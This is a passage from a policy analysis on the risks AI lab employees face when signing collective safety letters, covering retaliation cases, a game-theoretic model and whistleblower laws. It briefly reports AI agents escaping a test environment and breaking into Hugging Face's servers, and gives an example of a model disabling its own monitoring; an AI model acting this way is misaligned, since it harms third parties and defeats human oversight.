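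On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. In June it said that former employees could join share sales on the same terms as current staff.

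A longer list of critics would have done little against this threat, because OpenAI made it to departing employees one at a time, and one person's refusal to sign did not protect the next person's equity. Publicity ended the threat within a week. It probably helped that nearly everyone still at OpenAI held the same kind of equity and had as much reason to object as those leaving.

### Rules about confidential information

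The engineer knows about the shortened safety tests only because she works on them, and most of what she knows is confidential. If she complains, the lab can investigate how she handled information without mentioning her signature.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported the firings but couldn't establish what the two had leaked. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, gives Aschenbrenner's account. He says he wrote a memo about protecting the company's models and technical secrets from spies, shared it with the board after a major security incident, and got an official warning from human resources for doing so. He also says that before firing him, OpenAI questioned him at length about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done when the board dismissed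 Altman.

Employers can also give reasons for firing someone that have nothing to do with information. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* relays a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report about a top safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and outsiders can't tell who is right.

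A long list of signers could even help a lab find violations to punish. Suppose one employee in ten has broken an information rule in the past year, perhaps by sending a file to a personal account. A lab that checks the records of three signers has a 27 percent chance of finding a violation. If it checks 70, it can expect to find seven violators, and it will almost certainly find at least one person it can fire for a reason it can defend. This is true even though a longer list doesn't make any individual signer more likely to have broken a rule.

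### Three dismissals in October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired both of them and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team.

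OpenAI said that Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom it had fired, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 8 October the three published a four-page reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they told three of the company's oversight bodies that they had acted within the norms of their jobs and that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

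Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still working out its rules for an unprecedented investigation. Wang says OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She says the executive's messages were mixed in with hers, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

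Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable, so that people can still check what the models are doing. He says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information. They had also heard a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but they say the company never raised it with them.

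OpenAI said on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose what the three researchers had done.

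Both sides could be partly right. An employee may break a real rule, and her employer may enforce it more strictly because she has been inconvenient. To find out, you would need to know how OpenAI treats similar mistakes by people outside the safety team, and neither side has published anything about that.

The case is weak evidence about what happens to people who sign letters. Korbak and colleagues say that Wang coined the term "pacing", which the petition *Pacing the Frontier* made popular, and they count 394 OpenAI signers. But neither Korbak and colleagues nor OpenAI has said that the petition played any part in the firings, and the company had endorsed it. The firings are more relevant to employees whose work involves outsiders. If these employees can't tell which conversations the lab allows, they may avoid all of them.

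The three also feared that OpenAI would use their firing as a pretext for ending its work with METR, but that has not happened. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. The assessors can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information. It is less clear whether an employee who talks to them is any safer than Korbak was.

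### Visas, projects and references

H-1B workers who lose their jobs have only a short time to find a new sponsor, which can keep them quiet even if the lab never threatens them. The lab could also delay or withdraw its support for a worker's permanent residence. Both are plausible, but there is no publicly known case of an AI lab using immigration status against someone who signed a letter.

Researchers also depend on the lab for computing power, so a lab could sideline critics by limiting their access to it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He was describing the company's priorities and didn't call the shortage a punishment.

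Moving her to another team would attract even less notice. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had reassigned all seven members of a group that promoted its stated mission. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI moved its work on catastrophic risks into several existing teams in August 2026, though OpenAI denied disbanding the group responsible for that work. Nothing suggests that either change was retaliation, but labs reorganise so often that a signer would struggle to prove that her own transfer was retaliatory.

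The clearest allegations of retaliation by managers come from two organisers of a 2018 employee walkout at Google. The following spring, Claire Stapleton said her manager had told her she would lose half her team, and Meredith Whittaker said she would have to give up her work on AI ethics to stay at the company. Google denied retaliating.

A bad reference could matter in a field with only a few large employers. In January 2026, the lab Thinking Machines fired its co-founder Barret Zoph, reportedly telling staff that the reason was "unethical conduct". OpenAI hired him immediately, and an executive there said the move had been in progress for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). His case wasn't a safety dispute, and he was a senior researcher who had worked at OpenAI before. A rival lab would know much less about a junior engineer and might give more weight to what her old manager said.

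| Means of pressure | Evidence at AI labs | Would a longer list help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity | A normal result of any dismissal | Only by making dismissal less likely |
| Vested equity, share sales and exit agreements | OpenAI threatened leavers until May 2024, with no known cancellations | Not much, since each leaver faced the threat separately |
| Leak investigations | OpenAI cited information handling in 2024 and 2026; some of those it fired dispute the motive | Less for anyone with a violation on record |
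| Work visas | Plausible, with no known case | Only by making dismissal less likely |
| Projects and computing power | Google organisers alleged lost work; no known case against signers at the other labs | Perhaps, if signers compare notes |
| References | Plausible, with no known case | Unclear |

### When does an employer fight?

Cashman models what an employer does once the names are public. It can fight the group or give way. Let *q* be the chance that the group survives a fight. If the group survives, or if the employer never fights, the employer suffers a loss *d*. A fight costs it *c*. Since a fight prevents the loss with probability 1 − *q*, the employer fights when

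*d* × (1 − *q*) > *c*.

Suppose the engineer's letter would cost her lab $10 million in lost business, and fighting the group would cost $4 million in legal fees and recruitment. The lab then fights if the group has less than a 60% chance of surviving, and gives in if the chance is higher.

The signers don't know the lab's costs, so they don't know where this break-even point lies. Let *F*(*q*) be the chance that it lies at or below *q*, in which case the lab gives way. The chance that the lab fights and wins is

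(1 − *F*(*q*)) × (1 − *q*).

If every break-even point between 0 and 1 is equally likely, *F*(*q*) is simply *q*.

| Group's chance of surviving a fight, *q* | Chance that the lab fights | Chance that it wins if it fights | Chance that it suppresses the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The lab is less likely to attack a stronger group, and less likely to win if it does. Much of the stronger group's protection comes from deterrence. If the lab fought every group regardless of the odds, it would suppress the strongest group with probability 0.20, five times as high as when it chooses whether to fight.

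The same group can protect one signer and not another, because people differ in how much risk they will accept, as they did with the call to sign at noon. If punishment would be ten times as bad for someone as speaking would be good, she needs *q* to be at least 0.68. If it would be fifty times as bad, she needs at least 0.86. A group with a *q* of 0.8 would therefore protect the first person well enough, but not the second.

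Nobody has measured *q* at a lab, and the model spreads break-even points evenly only to simplify the arithmetic. It also assumes safety in numbers, since adding people never lowers *q*.

Cashman also assumes that the employer's stakes stay fixed as the group grows, which may be wrong at a lab. Five signers might cost the lab only $1 million in lost business, so it would not spend $4 million to fight them, however weak they were. Two hundred signers might cost it $10 million, and it would then fight them if their *q* was below 0.6. Over part of the range between five and two hundred signers, each new signer could make the others less safe.

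### Organisers and ordinary signers

A lab can punish some signers and not others. In another version of the model, Cashman lets the employer decide separately about each signer. It punishes her if she would do it more harm than punishing her would. Punishing a signer does the employer more harm when the group is larger, so a larger group makes every member safer, including people who were already public, but the most damaging members always run the highest risk. If the harm from punishing a signer rises in proportion to the group's size, an organiser who would do ten times as much harm as an ordinary signer needs a group ten times as large to be equally safe.

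Cashman finds a similar pattern in research on American union campaigns, where employers have fired activists to send a signal to other union supporters. Researchers disagree about how often employers illegally fire activists. Campaigns at technology companies are more like the engineer's case.

| Campaign | People who took part | Known dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Google letter against military AI work, 2018 | Over 3,000 | None |
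| Google walkout over sexual harassment, November 2018 | About 20,000 | None for taking part, but two organisers alleged retaliation and left |
| Amazon climate comments, January 2020 | Over 350 | Two leaders, three months later |
| Google sit-ins over an Israeli government contract, April 2024 | Dozens | About 50 |

The Amazon campaign looks most like a published social assurance contract. Amazon had warned two leaders of a climate group, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, that they could lose their jobs for speaking to the press. More than 350 colleagues then broke the same communications policy by publishing critical comments under their own names in a single post. Amazon didn't fire the 350, but in April it fired Cunningham and Costa, who had by then begun supporting warehouse workers. It said they had repeatedly violated internal policies.

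Google has also fired prominent critics whom it accused of breaking information rules. In November 2019 it dismissed four employees who had been active in protests, accusing them of breaching data security. A year later it parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a research paper. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. More than 2,000 colleagues signed a protest letter, apparently without losing their jobs. The following February, Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

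This record is fairly encouraging for someone who signs after many others have, but discouraging for the engineer who organises the letter. A custodian can keep the organiser's role secret until publication, and perhaps afterward if the letter doesn't name its author. But colleagues will remember who first approached them, and someone may tell a manager.

Large campaigns may also have been safe for reasons other than their size. Employees are more willing to sign when they expect their employer to be lenient, so the longest lists will tend to appear at the most tolerant companies. Signing a letter is also less disruptive than occupying an office, which may be why Google fired about 50 people within a week over office occupations in 2024. A company's response to protest can also change. Google let its military AI contract lapse after thousands of employees objected in 2018, but it accepted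 classified military work in 2026 despite staff protests.

Some employers punish organisers before many people can sign. In June 2022, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, fired several employees within two days of their circulating an internal letter that criticised Elon Musk. A secret contract would have protected those organisers better than an open letter if nobody had told management about it. But after publication, they would still have faced an employer willing to fight them.

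### Penalties that are harder to see

Firing signers makes news, but a lab can also pass them over for promotion or give them smaller equity grants. These penalties do the lab little harm, and it can spread them over years. The lab doesn't have to defend them in public, so much of what deters retaliation in Cashman's model disappears.

A larger group makes quiet penalties easier to detect. Suppose a quarter of comparable staff are promoted in a given year. If none of four signers is promoted, that is weak evidence of a penalty, because it would happen by chance about 32 percent of the time. If only seven of 70 are promoted, chance is a poor explanation, because the probability of so few promotions is about 1 in 700. The signers would have to share their results and find a fair comparison group, and by then they would already have lost the promotions.

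An employer can easily disguise retaliation as a layoff by citing budgets or a change in strategy. A lab could also cut the engineer's whole department without knowing who had signed. Cashman notes that employers can use such blanket measures against an open letter as well as a contract. These measures can shrink the contract's advantage over an open letter, but not reverse it.

AI tools could weaken safety in numbers more directly by making signers easier to replace, which would make a fight cheaper for the lab. In the $10 million example, halving the cost of a fight from $4 million to $2 million raises the break-even point from 0.6 to 0.8. The lab would then attack a group with a *q* of 0.7 that it would previously have left alone. The group may also become less likely to survive a fight, because its members can do less harm by quitting. No lab is known to have replaced critics in this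 way. For now, signers who supervise many AI agents and know where those agents fail may be harder to replace than before.

### Why silence can look like safety

If fear keeps 100 employees from signing an open letter, the lab has nobody to punish and outsiders see no retaliation. If a contract instead publishes all 100 names and the group has a *q* of 0.8, then with the even spread of break-even points, the lab has a 20 percent chance of fighting and a 4 percent chance of succeeding. Visible retaliation is now more likely, but the chance that these employees' views stay suppressed has fallen from 100 percent to 4 percent. Cashman proves that the chances of visible retaliation and suppression move in opposite directions for anyone who would go public through a contract but not through an open letter.

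The 4 percent still matters to the people affected. Someone who loses her job may be worse off than if she had kept quiet, even if signing was a reasonable risk when she took it. In Cashman's model, the people a contract adds to the public list have the most to lose from speaking or the least to gain. At a lab they might include junior staff and visa holders, so losing a fight with the lab could hurt them more than it would have hurt the signers of an open letter with few names.

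The number of people a lab fires is therefore an incomplete measure of how it treats dissent, because it leaves out those who stayed silent. OpenAI says it never cancelled a former employee's vested equity, so a researcher who counted only cancellations before 2024 would have found none and might have concluded that former employees could speak freely. Counting firings after October 2026 could mislead in the same way. If Korbak and colleagues are right that their former colleagues are now afraid, OpenAI may fire fewer people for talking to outsiders next year because fewer of them do it.

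## Which signers does the law protect?

American law protects employees better if they take a complaint to a regulator than if they publish it. Most whistleblower laws list the people to whom an employee may report, and these lists rarely include the public. This is a drawback for social assurance contracts, which lead to publication if enough people sign.

Suppose 70 employees in California publish a statement that their lab's safety testing is inadequate. Forty of them work on safety, and ten of the 70 are team leads who can hire and discipline people. Most American employers can fire someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and the First Amendment restricts only the government. To challenge being fired over the statement, signers need a specific law that covers them, what they said and the audience they chose.

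### The right to act together

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees a right to "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It suits a joint letter because it protects employees who act together and doesn't restrict them to a list of permitted recipients, so they can take a dispute to the press.

Seventy people who sign one letter are acting in concert, but it is less clear that they are acting for mutual aid or protection, because the danger they describe is to the public. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees can be protected when they appeal to people outside their workplace, such as legislators, but not when the link to their interests as employees is too weak. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, found the link too weak in *Waters of Orchard Park*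 (2004), where nursing-home staff had called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building. The Board ruled that they had acted for the residents and not for themselves.

An older case is worse for the 70. During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station in Charlotte handed out leaflets that attacked the station's programmes but didn't mention the dispute. The station fired them, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the firings because it considered the leaflets disloyal. A letter that criticises the lab's safety testing without mentioning the people who do it looks a lot like those leaflets.

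The engineer can improve her chances of protection by also writing about working conditions. For example, she could add that testers now get two weeks for a job that used to take six, and that people who object lose their projects. Workload and retaliation are ordinary subjects of labour law. How the Board would treat such a letter from AI safety staff is still unsettled.

The Act doesn't protect supervisors or contractors. It defines supervisors by their powers, not their job titles, and those powers include hiring, disciplining or responsibly directing other employees with independent judgment. The ten team leads in the example would probably count as supervisors and so have no Section 7 rights. An organiser who asks senior staff to sign in order to reassure junior staff is therefore asking them to sign with less legal protection than the junior staff have.

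A fired signer has six months to file a charge with the Board, whose general counsel decides whether to pursue it. If she wins, she can get her job back and recover lost pay, but the Board can't fine the lab. The Board's lawyers brought a case over the 2022 firings at SpaceX but dropped it in 2026, after another federal agency concluded that SpaceX came under a separate labour law for railways and airlines. Staff at xAI, now part of SpaceX, may therefore be unable to rely on Section 7.

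### California's two whistleblower laws

California has a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, and a newer one for AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It also forbids contracts that would stop these employees from making protected reports.

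It is uncertain who is covered. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading could cover anyone with information-security duties, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. One critic told the San Francisco Public Press, in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that lawmakers had "winnowed down" the provisions to certain people and certain threats. In the example, the 40 safety staff have a fair claim to be covered. That includes any team leads among them, since SB 53 doesn't exclude supervisors.

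Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The law doesn't list journalists or the public, so going by its text, it protects none of the 70 for publishing their letter.

The law could protect some signers for sending the same letter to the attorney general, depending on what the letter disclosed. A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". She needs reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.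 Claiming only that testing is inadequate doesn't show any of this.

The engineer can also report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the lab promises certain tests before release in its framework and then skips them, it has broken California law. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false public claim that it ran the tests, unless it made the claim reasonably and in good faith. Section 1102.5 protects any of the 70 employees, not only the 40 safety staff, who have reasonable cause to believe the lab did either of these things and report it to a government agency or a superior. Before drafting anything, the engineer should compare what her lab does with what it promises in its framework.

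SB 53 covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two such developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, though others have probably qualified since.

The California Supreme Court held in 2023, in a case against a nightclub called Kolla's, that under section 1102.5 an employee can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows about it. The court rejected an argument similar to one a lab might make about a joint report, that the seventieth signer discloses nothing because the first 69 have already made the same complaint.

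If a covered employee sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". The court can order temporary relief during the case, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to do so. It can also award legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

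Suppose the 70 send their report to the attorney general and publish it the next day. The lab can't lawfully punish them for sending it, but could say it was punishing them for publishing it. It's unsettled whether publication would count as a legitimate, independent reason.

Covered employees can also complain anonymously through an internal channel, which large developers must provide. The developer must send the person who complained monthly updates and show the complaints to officers and directors every quarter, so forty such complaints would reach the board without names. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI warns that someone who complains in good faith but without reasonable cause could lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

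A separate California law bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities. Signing a letter that asks for new legislation, as *Pacing the Frontier* more or less did, might count as political activity, but signing a complaint about one lab's testing schedule is harder to describe that way.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 in many ways but has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, leaves employees' rights under other laws intact, and New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. Under that law, as published by the New York State Senate, an employee may disclose, or threaten to disclose, "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety"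 to a supervisor or a public body. She doesn't have to work on safety, identify a law that was broken or expect 50 deaths. In most cases, she must try to tell her employer before going to a public body.

The same law protects an employee who "objects to" a dangerous practice, and this clause doesn't specify who must hear the objection. Seventy employees in New York could argue that signing a public letter counts as objecting. A court might not accept this argument, because it would make the restriction to supervisors and public bodies nearly pointless.

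Illinois may come closest to protecting a public letter. Its *Public Act 0538*, better known as SB 315, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act's main whistleblower section closely follows California's, with almost the same definition of a covered employee. Both the Illinois act and California's SB 53 require an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes this requirement as going further than California's law.

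The more important difference is that SB 315 adds a sentence to the state's general Whistleblower Act barring employers from punishing someone who, in good faith, reveals or threatens to reveal a violation of the new AI law. Three older provisions of the Act protect disclosures to particular recipients, such as a government agency or a supervisor. The new sentence doesn't specify a recipient, so on a literal reading it protects someone who goes to a newspaper.

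No court has ruled on this reading, and one might decide that legislators didn't intend it. The employee would also have to allege a violation, not just poor testing. It's unclear whether the law would protect her if she were honestly mistaken, because the older provisions protect a "good faith belief" and the new sentence doesn't use that phrase. SB 315 creates no right to sue, so she would have to sue under the Whistleblower Act.

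Which state's law applies usually depends on where a person works, so two employees of the same lab who sign the same letter may have different rights if they work in different states.

### Federal law

Three U.S. senators from each party introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A company that retaliated would have to reinstate the person and pay double the lost wages. The company couldn't use a contract to waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

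The bill covers only disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people with the relevant authority inside the company. The 70 could meet this condition by sending their statement to one senator. Publishing it as well would raise the same difficulty as in California.

The bill had not moved past its first committee by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). That month two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes this as the whistleblower bill's best chance of reaching a vote. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important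 Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The final law may or may not include the amendment. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses.

Congress could also weaken the state protections. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a draft bill by Senate negotiators would override state AI laws. It is unclear whether the bill would remove SB 53's whistleblower rules, which are part of California's Labor Code.

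Under Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), nobody may impede a person from telling the agency's staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. If the engineer's lab had told investors that it ran tests it had skipped, the rule would protect her in reporting this to the SEC, but not in signing a public letter about it.

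Employees of publicly traded companies such as Alphabet and Meta have further protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a superior. Judges have read that list of recipients literally. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court that covers California held that the Act didn't protect two auditors who had talked to a Seattle newspaper. A California court interpreting SB 53 wouldn't have to follow that ruling, but it might read a similar list the same way.

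### Europe and Britain

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects public disclosure under certain conditions. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce systemic risks. Seriously inadequate testing can therefore be a breach in itself. The directive covers employees, managers, contractors and former staff, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true.

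The 70 could publish if they had already reported to the authorities and got no appropriate response within three months, or six in some cases. They could publish immediately if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach might be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or accomplish little. Whether a shortened testing schedule counts as an imminent danger is unsettled.

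A custodian could build the waiting period into the contract. Once seventy people had signed, she would send the statement to the authorities and publish the names only if they hadn't acted before the period ended. But she would have to keep the list secret for another three to six months, and the lab might release the model in the meantime.

An employer that punishes someone who has made a protected disclosure has to prove that it had other, justified grounds. The directive also protects people from liability for revealing confidential information if they reasonably believed this was necessary to expose the breach. These rights depend on national laws, so they help staff in Dublin or Paris but not in Zurich, which is outside the EU. It's unsettled how much they would help an engineer in San Francisco who reported to the EU's AI Office.

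Google DeepMind's staff in London come under the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show something like a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. Protection is simplest to get when she tells her employer. If she goes public, she must also believe that the information is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and behave reasonably in the circumstances. She must normally have already raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to expect retaliation if she told her employer. The rules are looser for an exceptionally serious failure.

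| Law | Signers it could cover | Does it protect a public letter? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labour law, Section 7 | Employees, but not supervisors or contractors | Yes, if it concerns their interests as employees; unsettled for public safety | Reinstatement and lost pay |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Not on its text | Lawsuit, temporary court orders, legal fees |
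| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | Not on its text | Lawsuit; fine of up to $10,000 |
| New York's general law | All employees | Only if publishing counts as objecting; unsettled | Lawsuit |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | All employees who report a violation of the AI law | Perhaps; untested | Lawsuit under the Whistleblower Act |
| Federal AI bill, if passed | Current and former employees and contractors | Not on its text | Reinstatement and double back pay |
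| EU directive | Almost anyone who works for the lab | Yes, after an unanswered report or in an emergency | Set by national law |
| UK law | Most workers, including managers | Yes, on strict conditions | Compensation with no upper limit |

### How the wording changes the risk

An opinion such as "We believe our lab's safety testing is inadequate" is the safest wording against a lawsuit from the lab, but it gives the signers their weakest whistleblower claim. The lab would find it hard to prove the opinion false, so a defamation suit is unlikely to succeed, and the sentence needn't reveal anything confidential. However, it discloses very little. British courts require a whistleblower's statement to have enough specific factual content, and California's laws protect disclosing "information".

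The statement "Our lab released its latest model without tests that its published framework requires" is a factual allegation. Because it describes a violation of SB 53, it makes a much stronger report to the attorney general. If it is false, the lab could sue for defamation. In the United States, a company that is prominent in the public debate would probably have to prove that the signers knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

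Factual allegations are also difficult for large groups, because each signer needs her own reasonable grounds for believing them. The 40 safety staff may have seen the test schedule, while the other 30 may be taking their word for it. The statement could say that the people who run the tests report the omission and that the rest support an independent investigation.

A statement that says "In an internal test on 3 March, the model switched off its own monitoring" would reveal a confidential detail. That detail might persuade more readers than any general complaint, but publishing it could breach the signers' employment contracts and possibly trade-secret law. It would also give the lab a reason to fire them whether or not they are right about safety, much like the reason OpenAI gave for its October dismissals. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who discloses a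 trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but this immunity doesn't cover a public letter.

The engineer could therefore write a public statement that gives the signers' opinion and describes their working conditions, and a confidential report to the attorney general that contains the allegation and the evidence. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law, but the attorney general can still pass them to the legislature, the governor and other agencies. Both documents would have to be final before anyone signed, because an endorsement covers only an exact text.

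### Is a sealed endorsement protected?

If the letter gets too few signatures and the custodian keeps the names secret, the lab can't punish the signers because it doesn't know who they are. But if the list leaks before publication, when it has, say, 50 names, it matters whether the law protects people who signed an unpublished letter.

The signers' best argument is Section 7. The Board has long treated preparing for group action as concerted activity, so signers who aren't supervisors are protected even before publication, provided the letter's subject qualifies. An employer can break the law by spying on such activity or coercively questioning staff about it, even if it never fires anyone. Union organising works similarly. Employees sign cards, the Board can order an election once 30 percent have signed, and the Board doesn't show the cards to the employer.

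Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who disclose information to specified recipients, and a sealed endorsement discloses nothing to any of them. SB 53 protects a covered employee "for disclosing" information. Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against someone who the employer believes "may disclose" information to a government agency or a superior. It probably doesn't protect a signer whose endorsement only permits publication. It is more likely to protect one whose endorsement also tells the custodian to send the statement to the attorney general, an instruction the organiser can add with almost no effort.

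New York and Illinois laws protect threats to disclose, but a threat normally has to reach the person threatened, and endorsements are sealed to keep the lab from learning of them. The EU and UK rules mainly concern reports and disclosures already made. No court is known to have ruled on a sealed endorsement under any of these laws, so signers can't safely assume that they apply.

### Could a lawyer or a union withhold the list?

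A lab that suspected a leak of trade secrets could sue and demand the names of everyone who signed. If the custodian is a lawyer, she might refuse by claiming attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. But a lawyer who only stores and counts signatures may not be giving legal advice, and courts tend to treat a client's identity as outside the privilege.

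In *Baird v. Koerner* (1960), a federal appeals court made an exception and let a lawyer withhold the names of clients for whom he had sent the tax authorities an anonymous payment, because naming them would have revealed why they had consulted him. Naming the people who signed a sealed letter would similarly reveal what they think of their employer. The lab could reply that the signers had agreed to publication if the threshold was reached and so never meant their names to stay confidential. The law on this question is unsettled. The signers would have a better case if each became the lawyer's client and received real advice about whether to sign.

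A union has a weaker claim to privilege in most courts. A California appeals court refused in 2003 to recognise a privilege for conversations between employees and their union representatives, although Illinois has created one by statute. Labour law may still stop the lab from interrogating a union official about members' activities. Any of these privileges would let a custodian refuse to answer in court but wouldn't protect the list from theft.

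## Who can hold the signatures without being able to leak them?

No one person can, because anyone who can read the list of signers can leak it. The engineer must either find a custodian whom her colleagues trust almost completely, or divide the job so that several people would have to collude to leak the names. She could hire a lawyer as custodian now, but the best systems for dividing the job still exist only as papers and prototypes.

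### What a single custodian could do

In *Conditional Disclosure*, Cashman suggests a law firm, a regulator, a union or an ombudsperson as custodian. Suppose the engineer picks a lawyer from outside the company. The lawyer checks each signer against a staff list, keeps the signed letters in a safe, and shreds them if fewer than 70 arrive by the deadline. He could lose his licence and clients if he cheated, and the engineer can add a contract with penalties and an outside audit.

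He still has a great deal of power. He knows from the first day who has signed. He could add ten invented names to a list of 60 to trigger publication, and the 60 real names would be public before anyone noticed. He could also receive 70 signatures and report only 55, and the signers couldn't contradict him because they don't know about each other. A court might order him to hand over the list, and legal privilege might not protect it. Someone might also break into his email.

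An ombudsperson on the lab's payroll would probably be a worse choice. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) notes that employees may doubt whether an internal office will treat a complaint about a senior person fairly. They may also doubt a commercial service's independence from its funders. The engineer's colleagues must also all trust the same custodian. In her department of 100, if the vanguard of 20 signs but only 60 percent of the other 80 trust the lawyer, he can collect at most 68 signatures, two short of the threshold.

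Spartacus.app, the website for conditional pledges, is also a single custodian. Its founders use or plan to use identity checks, two-factor logins and encryption of personal data, and they acknowledge that someone could set up a campaign as a trap. Encryption can keep outsiders from reading the names, but an operator who holds the key can read them at any time. A platform that runs out of money may also close before destroying the lists of names from campaigns that didn't get enough signatures.

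### How sure does a signer need to be?

A false contract is one that somebody sets up to collect names for the employer. A manager who suspects discontent could write a plausible letter, promise secrecy and see who signs. No AI lab is known to have done this, but employees can't easily rule it out when the invitation comes from someone they hardly know.

In Cashman's model, a false contract gives every name to the employer and never publishes the statement. A contract beats an open letter only if signers put the chance that it is genuine above

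(*h* + *k*) / (*h* + *k* + *qG*).

*h* is the harm that a leak does to a signer, *k* is the burden of signing, *q* is the share of possible turnout levels at which an honest custodian would publish, and *G* is the contract's gain over an open letter when nobody doubts the custodian. In the engineer's department, with a threshold of 70, *h* is 0.80, *k* is 0.06, *q* is 0.375 and *G* is 0.09. The formula gives 0.86/0.894, or about 96 percent, so the contract loses its advantage if her colleagues see even a 4 percent chance that the lawyer works for management. Cashman provides the formula and the inputs, but the result is a new calculation.

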